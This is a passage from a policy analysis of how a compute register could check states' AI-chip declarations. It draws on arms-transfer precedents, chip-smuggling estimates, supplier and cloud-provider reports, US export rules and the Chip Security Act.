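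Even so, SIPRI's coverage is much wider than the Register's. SIPRI identified 162 states that received major arms in 2021–25, more than twice the number that now file a return in a typical year.

### The tanks declared for Kenya

In September 2008, Somali pirates hijacked the *Faina*, a ship carrying 33 T-72 tanks from Ukraine to the Kenyan port of Mombasa. The shipping papers listed Kenya's defense ministry as the recipient. The US Navy's Fifth Fleet said the weapons were for Southern Sudan, then an autonomous region of Sudan with its own army. Officials from Kenya, Southern Sudan and Ukraine all denied this, according to *The Risk of Diversion of Ukrainian Arms Exports in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Holtom 2011).

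Ukraine had reported earlier deliveries to Kenya in its Register return for 2007. The government reported 77 T-72s for that year, far more than the pirates had found. If Kenya had also reported 77, the two reports would have matched exactly, and the real destination would have remained hidden.

*Skirting the Law*, Lewis's study for the Small Arms Survey, used contracts and shipping documents marked "MOD/GOSS" to link weapons that Ukraine had reported sending to Kenya with Southern Sudan. GOSS was the usual abbreviation for the Government of Southern Sudan, and the types of weapons in the contracts matched those Ukraine had reported.

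Lewis also traced three ships. The first left Ukraine in September 2007, the second left that December with 42 tanks, and the third was the *Faina*. If Ukraine counted the first two shipments in its 2007 total, the first ship carried the other 35 tanks, but Lewis did not obtain its full cargo list. A witness saw night convoys of tanks near the Sudanese border in late 2007 and February 2008. Three more witnesses later saw tanks that looked like T-72s at military sites near Juba, the Southern Sudanese capital, and satellite images showed vehicles the size of T-72s there.

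Kenya said it was replacing its British-built Vickers tanks with the T-72s. But in May 2007, after Ukraine had signed the contract for the T-72s, Kenya imported 2,000 tank shells from India. The shells were 105 mm, which fit a Vickers tank's gun but not the 125 mm gun of a T-72. The import makes Kenya's explanation less convincing, though it does not prove where the T-72s went.

The evidence is stronger for the earlier shipments than for the *Faina*'s tanks. In May 2009, a Southern Sudanese army spokesperson confirmed that the army had T-72s but denied that the *Faina*'s cargo belonged to the army. According to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, *Jane's Defence Weekly* used satellite images to follow tanks moving north from Mombasa but did not conclude that those from the *Faina* had reached Southern Sudan. Bruxelles2's *Faina tanks for South Sudan* (2010) reported that, according to a leaked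 American diplomatic cable, Kenya's defense ministry had bought T-72s and other weapons for Southern Sudan.

Ukraine's return was useful even though it named Kenya. Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin (2022) write in *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* that governments used it in confidential consultations and that it allowed a public debate about Kenya's role. Investigators learned from the return how many tanks to look for, and they found evidence of the destination from other sources. A chip declaration could be useful in the same way. If a country declared 10,000 accelerators but its data centers had room for only 2,000, investigators would have good reason to ask where the others were.

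### What the Transparency Barometer scores

The Small Arms Survey's Small Arms Trade Transparency Barometer rates how much governments publish about their small-arms exports. Holtom and Pavesi (2018), in *The 2018 Small Arms Trade Transparency Barometer*, assessed 49 major exporters on 42 criteria, using information about their activities in 2015. They grouped the criteria under seven headings:

| Heading | Maximum points |
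|---|---|
| Timeliness | 1.5 |
| Access and consistency | 2 |
| Clarity, including information on export controls | 5 |
| Comprehensiveness | 6.5 |
| Deliveries | 4 |
| Licences granted | 4 |
| Licences refused | 2 |
| Total | 25 |

Switzerland came first with 21.75 points, and the average was 12.35. Iran, North Korea and the United Arab Emirates scored zero. Britain came joint second with 20 points because it published detailed information about licences, although it provided none on small-arms deliveries. A government can therefore score highly without publishing the figures needed to check an importer's report.

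According to Small Arms Survey's *The Small Arms Trade Transparency Barometer*, the Barometer draws on national reports, treaty reports, UN Register returns and customs data. It doesn't test whether the published figures are accurate, so a government that published full details of 90 percent of its exports and concealed the rest could score better than one that published honest but incomplete totals.

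The scorers can also misunderstand what a government has published. Earlier editions gave Germany points for reporting deliveries because its Register returns didn't usually indicate otherwise. Germany's first Arms Trade Treaty report then showed that the figures were for licences, so Holtom and Pavesi stopped awarding those points, though nothing about German exports had changed.

A similar score for chip declarations could encourage governments to report models, quantities and locations, but it would be a poor way to decide which declarations to trust.

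### Estimating chip sales, owners and data centers

Researchers outside the chip industry estimate the number of AI accelerators much as SIPRI tracks weapons, by combining public sources. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimates chip sales from company accounts, other disclosures and reports by analysts and journalists. In January 2026 it estimated the world's total AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. That estimate is now nearly a year old, and the market is growing fast.

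An invented example shows how the method works and why the results are uncertain. A chipmaker reports $50 billion in quarterly data-center revenue. Analysts think that 80 to 85 percent of it came from accelerators rather than networking equipment, and that the average accelerator sold for $30,000 to $40,000:

lowest estimate = $50 billion × 0.80 ÷ $40,000 = 1.0 million chips

highest estimate = $50 billion × 0.85 ÷ $30,000 ≈ 1.4 million chips

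Even if the revenue figure is exact, the estimates differ by about 400,000 chips. Converting the chip counts to H100-equivalents adds more uncertainty, because the analysts also have to estimate how many of each model the company sold.

Estimating who owns the chips is harder. Chipmakers often sell to server makers rather than to the final owner, and their accounts may give a large customer's share of revenue without naming the customer. Researchers can use a cloud company's capital spending as a clue, but that spending also covers land, buildings and ordinary servers. A cloud company may also rent its chips to an AI developer, so the owner and the user can be different companies in different countries.

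Epoch AI tracks data centers using satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Cooling equipment is often visible from above, and its size roughly indicates how much power a site can use. If a site can supply 100 megawatts to its computers and cooling, and each accelerator needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the supporting equipment, the site can power about 50,000 to 71,000 accelerators.

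That figure is an estimate of capacity, and some halls may be empty, so it is an upper limit, like the quantity on an arms export licence. A government that declared 150,000 such accelerators at the site would probably be wrong, but a declaration of 30,000 might simply mean that the site is half finished. Satellite images are much better at revealing that a government has left a large site off its declaration, though they may not help with a few hundred servers in an ordinary office building.

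### How many chips reached China illegally?

CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its probabilistic model extrapolates from known cases and allows for doubts about the reports. In 2023, the same researchers had forecast a median of 12,500 chips for 2024, about one-eleventh of the later estimate.

The known cases include an order for servers containing 2,400 H100s for $120 million, another order worth $103 million, and $390 million of servers that three people arrested in Singapore allegedly diverted. At the first order's price of $50,000 per chip, the three cases involve about 12,000 chips, less than a tenth of the median estimate. Most of the estimate therefore depends on how many cases remain undiscovered.

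CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among sellers who stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 GPUs and listings of individual cards about 400. These figures implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS cautioned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. For instance, two sellers might have advertised the same servers, or a broker might have listed chips they only hoped to obtain.

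One Chinese start-up founder also estimated that the country had more than 100,000 H100s. The similar figures are reassuring only if the founder and the sellers had different information. Both of their figures are for the number of chips in China at one time, whereas the 140,000 is an estimate of how many arrived in a year.

CNAS allows for as few as 10,000 smuggled chips in its summary, but later says the evidence strongly suggests at least 100,000. The wider range, which starts at 10,000, seems more defensible given the quality of the evidence. Under that range, smuggled chips could have provided 1 to 40 percent of the computing capacity for training AI models that China acquired in 2024, with a median estimate of 10 percent.

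Later reporting supports the view that smuggling was substantial. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At $50,000 each, that would be 20,000 chips, or 80,000 a year if the pace continued. The number may have been lower, because many of the chips were newer, more expensive models.

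A chip's model affects how strongly its presence in China suggests smuggling. Nvidia released the H100 after the United States had restricted such chips, so one in China probably arrived illegally. An older A100 might have come from a stockpile bought before the restrictions. Licensed H200s began reaching China in 2026, so an H200 for sale there is no longer proof of smuggling.

Chip investigators also have less physical evidence than arms investigators. Researchers were able to trace the chips inside Russian weapons because Ukrainian soldiers had recovered the weapons. CNAS notes that nobody in China has a similar incentive to uncover smuggling, and that researchers who collect information there risk official retaliation. The American export-control agency had only six officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. Accelerators are also harder for a witness to recognize in transit than tanks,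 because they travel in ordinary boxes, and smugglers have labeled shipments as tea or toys.

These uncertainties limit how well outside estimates could test a declaration. A Chinese declaration of either 50,000 or 200,000 smuggled H100s for 2024 would have fallen within CNAS's range. The estimate would be more useful for challenging a declaration of zero.

### When outside estimates repeat official figures

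An outside database can't confirm a figure that it took from the official return. If Ukraine reports exporting 77 tanks to Kenya, SIPRI uses that return, and a newspaper quotes SIPRI, the figure appears to have three sources but has only one. SIPRI documents its sources in the database, so an analyst can check for this problem.

The same applies to chips:

| Outside estimate | Where the information comes from | What it can help check |
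|---|---|---|
| Weapons entry based on a Register return | The reporting government | The other government's return |
| Weapons entry based on photographs or witnesses | People outside the reporting process | Both governments' returns |
| Chip sales based on revenue | The chipmaker | Importing states' declarations, if destinations are known |
| Site capacity based on satellite images | Images and assumptions about power use | Declared sites, within a wide range |

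Suppose a chipmaker reports selling 1.2 million accelerators, and an outside group estimates the same number from the chipmaker's revenue. The match suggests the sales report is consistent with the company's accounts, which auditors and investors also examine. But if the accounts leave out a sale, the estimate will too.

Combining estimates is most useful when they can go wrong for different reasons. A chipmaker's accounts might include sales that don't show up in satellite images, while the images might show a data center whose owner bought its chips from smugglers. A chip register's staff should therefore keep the estimates separate, record where each came from, and investigate when they differ by more than their error ranges allow.

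## Reports from chipmakers and server makers

Outside researchers have to estimate chip sales, but the companies that make and sell AI accelerators have invoices, packing lists and delivery receipts. The staff of a chip register could ask these companies for reports based on those records. No company has records of an accelerator's whole path from silicon wafer to data center, so the staff would have to combine several companies' reports.

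### What each company knows

| Company | What it can report first-hand | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Wafers and dies made, and the customer that ordered them | Who the customer is really buying for |
| Packager | Dies and memory received, finished accelerators shipped | Who will buy the accelerators |
| Chip designer | Models and quantities sold, and the first buyer | Where that buyer's customers install them |
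| Server maker | Which accelerators went into which servers, and the delivery address | Whether the address is a data center or a stop on the way |
| Distributor | Who bought the servers next | What that buyer did with them |

A foundry knows exactly how many wafers it processed, but not how many accelerators they became. With invented but realistic numbers, 1,000 wafers might hold 60 large dies each, of which 70 percent work. If each accelerator needs two dies and the packager spoils 5 percent of what it assembles, the result is:

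1,000 × 60 × 0.70 = 42,000 working dies

42,000 ÷ 2 × 0.95 = 19,950 accelerators

An analyst who had only the wafer count and guessed that 60 to 80 percent of the dies worked would estimate between 17,100 and 22,800 accelerators, so the designer could leave 2,000 out of its report without anyone noticing. The packager's report would narrow that range a great deal, because packagers count finished accelerators. They also use a fixed number of memory stacks for each one. If a model needs eight stacks, 20,000 accelerators use 160,000, and the memory makers should have sold at least that many.

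The chip designer's records are the best source for models and quantities, but the designer often sells first to a server maker. An invoice for 8,000 accelerators may therefore list a factory in Taiwan and no data center. Suppose the factory builds them into 1,000 servers, then ships 700 to a cloud company's own site and 300 to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor sells 200 of those to data centers in Malaysia and 100 to a small reseller that files no reports.

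| Reports available | Accelerators traced to a data center |
|---|---|
| Designer only | 0 of 8,000 |
| Designer and server maker | 5,600 |
| Designer, server maker and distributor | 7,200 |

Suppliers lose track of the last 800 accelerators once they reach the reseller. The server maker's report adds the most here because the cloud company bought directly, which is probably typical of the market as a whole. Nvidia said in early 2025 that large cloud companies provided about half of its data-center revenue. These companies order in bulk for well-known sites. The sales that suppliers lose track of are mostly smaller and go through intermediaries, and these are also the most useful to smugglers.

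All five companies may report the same accelerator, so the register's staff should compare the reports with each other and never add them together.

### Suppliers report 100,000 chips and the state declares 80,000

Take a state that had no accelerators when the register began and makes none of its own. Over several years, suppliers report sending it 100,000. Its companies re-export 12,000 and retire 3,000, and its government declares 80,000.

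| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Suppliers report sending | 100,000 |
| Re-exported | −12,000 |
| Retired | −3,000 |
| Expected stock | 85,000 |
| Declared stock | 80,000 |
| Unexplained | 5,000 |

Five thousand chips is about 6 percent of the expected stock, so a discrepancy of that size would count as a match under any tolerance that analysts have applied to arms reports. But if the chips are H100s, it is more than 300 times the 16-chip threshold in the draft superintelligence treaty. A percentage tolerance that works for tanks would let a large state hide a substantial data center.

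Ordinary business records might explain most of the gap:

| Record | What it might show | Chips explained |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery receipts | Chips still in transit on the date of the declaration | 1,800 |
| Distributors' stock lists | Chips in warehouses, if the state counted only installed ones | 1,100 |
| Repair records | Faulty chips that owners had sent back to the maker | 600 |
| Serial numbers | Chips that two suppliers had both reported delivering | 500 |
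| Still unexplained | | 1,000 |

The register's staff could then ask which buyers had received the last 1,000 chips and send inspectors to their sites, which would be much easier than searching a whole country.

The 12,000 re-exports and 3,000 retirements need checking too. If those numbers come only from the government whose declaration is in question, it could have invented some or all of them, and the true gap could be anywhere from 5,000 to 20,000. Re-exports are easier to confirm because another country should have received the chips. Confirming retirements would require evidence from a recycler or from an inspector who watched the chips being destroyed.

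This calculation can also point to the wrong country. If a smuggler buys 5,000 accelerators for a site in Malaysia and sends them on to China, the suppliers will honestly report 5,000 chips for Malaysia. The shortage then appears in Malaysia's accounts, while China's declaration matches the suppliers' reports. A gap shows where the chips were last recorded, and the government that has to explain it may not have known they had left.

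### Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia's annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 listed $23.7 billion of revenue from Singapore, 18 percent of the company's total. That made Singapore its second-largest market, after the United States. Some readers took this figure as a sign that huge numbers of chips were passing through Singapore to China.

Nvidia sorted its revenue by customers' billing addresses. In the same annual report, Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralize invoicing and that it almost always shipped the products elsewhere. Shipments to Singapore were less than 2 percent of revenue.

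| Singapore, fiscal year to January 2025 | Revenue | Equivalent in $30,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| By billing address | $23.7 billion | 790,000 |
| By shipping address | Under $2.6 billion | Under 87,000 |

The last column is only an illustration, since Nvidia also sells networking equipment and gaming chips. But if a register had used the billing figures, Singapore could have truthfully declared 80,000 accelerators and still appeared to be hiding about 700,000. In May 2025, Nvidia's finance chief said that orders from US-based customers made up more than 99 percent of the revenue from H100, H200 and Blackwell data-center chips billed to Singapore.

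So the large number was mostly an accounting matter, but some chips may still have been diverted in Singapore. Nvidia's actual shipments there were more than large enough to include the servers in the $390 million diversion case. A shipping address may also belong to a server maker or a warehouse, so a register would need to list the billing address, the delivery address and the intended data center separately.

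A later Singaporean case shows how investigators use a supplier's records. American officials suspected Megaspeed, a data-center company, of routing Nvidia chips to China. According to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its "direct or indirect sales" to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person.

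Accounts differ on what happened next. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report that the Commerce inquiry stalled after the lawyer intervened. The joint statement describes a handover to the Justice Department, which took the lead in a criminal investigation. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges or court filings as of December 1 and quotes Commerce as saying it acted "strictly by the book".

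Whichever account is right, Commerce asked for the sales records only after it became suspicious, and it had to ask a company with a commercial interest in the outcome. If Nvidia and its distributors had been filing routine reports, officials would already have had those figures.

### How TSMC made chips for Huawei without selling to it

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of American export controls. In October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator, and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC had made a matching chip for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. It suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. The United States put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025.

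In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had them all. Huawei's next model, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so two million would be enough for about a million accelerators.

If a chip register had existed, TSMC could have reported two million dies for Sophgo. An auditor who checked the report only against TSMC's invoices, bank records and shipping papers would have found nothing wrong, but the report would still have misled readers about who was getting the chips. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter controls, described TSMC as still under investigation in March 2026, so whether the company should have noticed remains an open legal question.

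A comparison with reports from the next companies in the chain might have exposed the problem. Two million large dies should become many finished accelerators, which somebody should be selling. If Sophgo had reported only modest sales, staff could have asked where the rest of the dies were. But Sophgo could also have reported false sales or a large stock of unsold chips, and a packager in China might have confirmed its account. The discovery came from examining a chip, not from sales records.

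A register could at least separate what a supplier knows from what its customer has told it. TSMC could report as fact how many dies it delivered to Sophgo, and enter the intended product and final user in a separate field marked as the customer's claim. Readers would then know which part of the report TSMC was vouching for, and TSMC would have less reason to fear punishment for passing on a customer's lie.

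### What suppliers already have to report

American export rules have moved some way toward supplier-side reporting since the Huawei discovery. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, issued its foundry due-diligence rule. Under the rule, BIS presumes that any logic chip a foundry makes with sufficiently advanced technology is a restricted data-center chip until someone shows otherwise, so foundries can no longer simply accept a customer's assurance that its order is harmless.

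The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) summarizes the ways to overcome the presumption: BIS has approved the chip's designer, the designer qualifies for a temporary status called "authorized", or the chip goes through an approved packager. Under the original rule, the packager had to confirm that the finished product stayed below a transistor limit, in most cases 30 billion. By comparison, Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. Packagers are well placed to check this because a designer could order several small dies and have them joined later, and the foundry might never see the combined product. Foundries must also report to BIS on their sales to designers that are authorized but not yet approved.

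BIS has been slow to put the whole system in place. Designers originally had until April 13, 2026 to apply for approval, but BIS extended the deadline to December 31 to give itself and them more time. Applicants can then keep the temporary status for another 180 days. In August 2026 a House member was still asking the government to enforce the Biden-era rule that chipmakers check their customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

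The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, tightened enforcement by removing some of the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places that need a licence for advanced AI chips. The location of a designer's ultimate parent company also counts, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese firm therefore can't escape the rule by opening a subsidiary in Singapore, provided the foundry finds out who owns it.

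Within days of the change, TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). The affected technology is about ten years old, and companies also use it for phones, televisions and cars. A foundry that must prove a chip is harmless will sometimes hold back harmless chips, at least until the paperwork is done.

The same November rule may contain the closest thing in current law to a supplier's delivery report. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but only if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. BIS should therefore receive information on most chips that legally enter these countries, through either a licence application or a report.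 The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

Exporters that sell to China also have to count chips to comply with a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register. The rule limits a seller's total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If a designer has shipped 500,000 H200s for American use, it can ship up to 250,000 to China and Macau. To show that it is within the limit, the designer needs to know how many of its chips ended up with users in the United States. That information tends to get lost when server makers and distributors come between the designer and the data center.

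All of this information goes to one government, for its own purposes. BIS doesn't compare it with states' declarations, because no state makes them. But the rules show that a government can require foundries, packagers and exporters to report on their customers, even when those companies are abroad.

### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers want to add checks after delivery. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025. That version would have given exporters 180 days to equip advanced chips with a way of verifying their location, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. It would also have required them to tell the Commerce Department if a chip was diverted, tampered with or found somewhere other than the place on its licence.

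Later drafts allow methods that don't depend on the chip itself. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several:

- Auditors could visit the buyer's site periodically or take an inventory there.
- An American-headquartered company that kept control of its chips could certify that it still had all of them.
- A trusted server could exchange signals with each chip to check roughly where it was.

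Inventories and certificates would be especially useful to a register because they produce counts. The signals could show that a particular chip had moved, but not how many chips a buyer should have. Working that out still has to start from the suppliers' sales records.

A company certificate is only as reliable as the company that signs it, and site visits have problems too. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the act's text calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can move or borrow equipment beforehand. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but this point requires little of it. Prosecutors have already alleged that smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers.

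Rehman also objects to the deadlines, which have become longer since the first version. A House text from August 2025, House Rules Committee (2025), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require location checks. Under another from June 2026, House Rules Committee (2026), the final regulations "may include" a duty to tell BIS whenever a check fails to confirm what it should. It would be better to require the regulations to include this duty. A failed check on a single chip may mean only a broken network connection, but a report of hundreds of failures at one site would be among the most valuable BIS could receive.

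The Chip Security Act is not yet law. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news report posted by the Office of Senator Banks, predicted that the Senate would fold it into the annual defense bill along with two other chip measures. On December 3, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed adding chip restrictions to the year-end defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress almost always passes the defense bill, so the Act now has a realistic chance of becoming law, but negotiators could still drop or weaken it.

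### Registers of chips and reports of resales

Under the Chip Security Act, an exporter would report a chip when something seemed to have gone wrong. A chip registry would also record ordinary changes of ownership. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed such a registry, combined with random inspections of registered chips, in a 2023 CNAS working paper. In 2025 CNAS published a draft notification rule that would go partway toward a registry, but neither the registry nor the rule is in force.

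A designer's own records often end at the first sale, but a register would cover later sales if each seller had to report the next buyer. A smuggler would probably not report the resale, but the register would still show the smuggler as the last recorded owner, much as a gun trace ends with the last recorded buyer, and inspectors could ask to see the chips. Smugglers could respond by setting up a company, buying chips through it and closing it before inspectors made contact. Requiring sellers to check that a new customer has a real data center could make this harder, though small resellers are unlikely to check well.

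*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes checks that companies or officials could introduce within about a year. Before a sale, an exporter could search corporate filings for hidden owners and compare the customer's stated purpose with its known business. After installation, timing signals could confirm roughly where the chips were. If something looked odd, an auditor could ask for a live video tour or visit the site.

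These methods would fill different gaps. A customer check can stop a bad sale, but it doesn't show what the customer does with the chips a year later. Timing signals work only once the chips are plugged in, so they reveal little while servers are on a ship or in a warehouse, which is when suppliers' shipping records are most useful. Video tours are cheap, but Avellar warns that a dishonest owner could stage one or fake the footage with AI.

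Avellar would have exporters and independent auditors do much of the work, because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar expects to be less than it needs. No system for accrediting auditors exists yet. Auditors would also have a conflict of interest if exporters chose and paid them, so an accrediting body would need to be willing to remove those who were too lenient.

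### What the treaty proposals would add

Research on international AI agreements has focused mostly on chip factories and data centers, and less on the sales between them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, proposes a registry of factories. With this registry, a verifier could compare what the factories produced with what chip designers said they sold. An unregistered factory would defeat this check, but an advanced foundry costs billions of dollars and is very hard to hide.

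*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways of checking how states use large numbers of AI chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programs. The chip-based methods need a starting list of chips, which suppliers' reports could provide. Whistleblowers could help correct that list. For example, a shipping clerk may know that a customer's servers never go to the address on the invoice, which comparing paperwork would not show.

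Harack and colleagues separate verification that a state carries out alone, such as satellite surveillance, from verification that needs the other state's cooperation. Supplier reports fall somewhere between, because if the suppliers are abroad, their governments have to cooperate but the declaring state doesn't. Harack and colleagues also think that outsiders could verify an agreement to share AI chips today, subject to political limits, whereas verifying rules on what data centers compute would need perhaps five years of serious preparation. Sales records can help verify chip sharing but contain almost nothing about computation, since an invoice doesn't show whether a chip's owner will use it to train a dangerous model or to recommend films.

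The table shows where the main measures stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | What suppliers would report or check | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry due-diligence rule | Who designed a chip, and whether it is a restricted one | In force since 2025; stricter since November 2026 |
| Limit on sales to China | Shipments to China compared with American use | In force since January 2026 |
| Reports for five countries | Exports to American-headquartered buyers | In force since November 2026; open for comment |
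| Chip Security Act | Location, diversion and tampering | Before Congress |
| Chip registry with resale reports | Each change of owner | Proposal |
| Registry of production facilities | Where firms make chips | Proposal |

### The companies' objections

Chip companies have focused their opposition on location tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposes the Chip Security Act. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports the association's argument that "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could damage foreign trust in American chips. In March 2026, the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

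The claim about feasibility now looks weak. In December 2025, Nvidia announced that it had developed technology that could meet some of the bill's requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Foster has an interest in the bill, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company didn't respond to a request for comment. But the private remarks are consistent with the product Nvidia had already announced. Other companies have publicly backed the bill, including GeoComply, though it sells location verification and may expect new business.

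The concern about trust is more serious, because foreign buyers already have some reason to fear that location checks would lead to remote controls. The prospect of easier licences may persuade a cloud company in Malaysia, but it will do little to persuade a buyer who distrusts the United States government.

Reporting sales raises fewer technical problems because companies already keep the records, but it still takes time. When BIS extended its deadline for chip designers, it estimated that 20 more approved designers would spend a total of 385 hours on the extra paperwork, or about 19 hours each. That is trivial for a firm that sells $30,000 accelerators. Resale reports would be more of a burden for a small distributor with a few staff and thousands of customers, so a register could exempt sales below a certain amount of computing power. The exemption would have to apply to a buyer's total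 over a year, because smugglers would otherwise split their orders to stay under the limit.

Confidential reporting would meet most of the companies' concerns about trade secrets. A firm might still be nervous about giving an international body a list of its best customers, and a leak would be hard to undo.

### China's objections

China objects to foreign tracking of chips on its territory. When its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, it mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. In August 2025, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of servers that they thought might end up in China. That report gives Chinese officials some basis for suspecting that the United States might track hardware without telling the buyer.

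Chinese law is another obstacle. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without the Chinese government's approval. A data center in Shanghai could therefore break the law by answering a BIS questionnaire about its chips. The June 2026 House text seems to have been written with such conflicts in mind, since it calls for officials to work out how the rules would apply in countries with data localization or privacy laws.

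Supplier reports avoid much of this difficulty. If Nvidia reports delivering 10,000 accelerators to Shanghai, it draws on its own files outside China, and no chip has to send a signal. China can't easily prevent such a report. But where a Chinese distributor makes the last sale, the useful records are in China, and the register's staff would need Beijing's permission to see them.

China would be more likely to give permission if the reports went to an international body and covered American data centers as thoroughly as Chinese ones. The body would also need strict limits on sharing the information. If the United States could use the reports to choose which Chinese companies to blacklist next, buyers would have a strong reason to order through front companies, and honest suppliers would file more reports like the one TSMC could have filed about Sophgo.

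## Reports from cloud providers on foreign customers

A company can use an AI accelerator without buying or receiving it. Cloud providers rent out the chips in their data centers over the internet, so a chip can be in one country, belong to a company in a second and be used by a customer in a third. A chipmaker's sales records may show the first two countries, but usually only the cloud provider knows the customer's country.

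### Three totals for the same chips

Suppose three states have 22,000 accelerators between them:

| Accelerators | Located in | Owner based in | Customer based in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | B | A | C |
| 6,000 | A | A | A |
| 4,000 | C | C | C |
| 2,000 | B | B | A |

The first row is a cloud company from A that built a data center in B, where electricity is cheap, and rents all of it to an AI developer in C. Each state's total depends on what it counts:

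| Basis of declaration | A | B | C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 6,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 | 22,000 |
| Ownership | 16,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 22,000 |
| Use | 8,000 | 0 | 14,000 | 22,000 |

The total is correct if all three states use the same basis. If A declares by ownership, B by location and C by use, they declare 42,000 accelerators, because all three count the 10,000 in the first row. If each state picks the basis that gives it the smallest number, they declare only 10,000 and leave out 12,000, even though each declaration is true on the basis that state chose.

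Inspectors need to know where the chips are, a verifier who wants sales records needs to know who owns them, and anyone worried about who is training powerful AI models needs to know who uses them. A register could record all three for each chip, as long as its staff never added figures for one to figures for another.

A register based only on ownership would understate the computing power used even by American companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud providers, so such a register would show two of the world's leading AI developers with hardly any chips.

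Ownership also needs a definition. If the cloud company in the example held its 10,000 chips through a subsidiary registered in B, both A and B could claim them. American export rules use the headquarters of the ultimate parent company. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for any company whose ultimate parent is in China. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy the chips, but could still rent the same chips without one from a nearby company.

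### What a provider can see

| Question | What the provider usually knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | The name, address and documents given at sign-up | Who ultimately owns or controls the customer |
| Who pays? | The account that paid, and how much | Who supplied the money |
| How much does the customer use? | The type and number of accelerators, and the hours | Whether the customer rents them to someone else |
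| Where is the customer? | The data center region and the internet addresses used to connect | The real location, if the customer connects through a relay |
| What is the work for? | The purpose the customer gave | The actual purpose |

Resale can hide the real user and inflate the total. If a provider rents 1,000 accelerators to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to a developer in China, the provider reports 1,000 for Singapore and the reseller reports 1,000 for China. An analyst who adds the reports gets 2,000. The reseller would have to name its supplier so that the register's staff could remove the duplicate.

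How much a provider knows about a customer's work also depends on the service. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents machines and installs its own software, so the provider may know little about the work. With platform as a service, the provider also manages the software that runs the customer's training jobs. With software as a service, the provider runs a finished product, such as a chatbot, and thousands of customers may share the same accelerators. A report on foreign customers should probably cover only the first two, since it would be hard to determine how many chips a chatbot subscriber uses.

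The customer checks that Avellar describes for chip exporters could also help cloud providers spot hidden owners and unlikely purposes. A provider would have reason to question a supposed film studio that rented 5,000 accelerators for a year, but a large technology company could plausibly need that many for almost any purpose.

### Converting accelerator-hours into chips

Providers bill by the accelerator-hour, meaning one accelerator rented for one hour. To compare their reports with a state's declaration, an analyst has to convert the hours into chips:

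chips = accelerator-hours ÷ (hours in the period × utilization)

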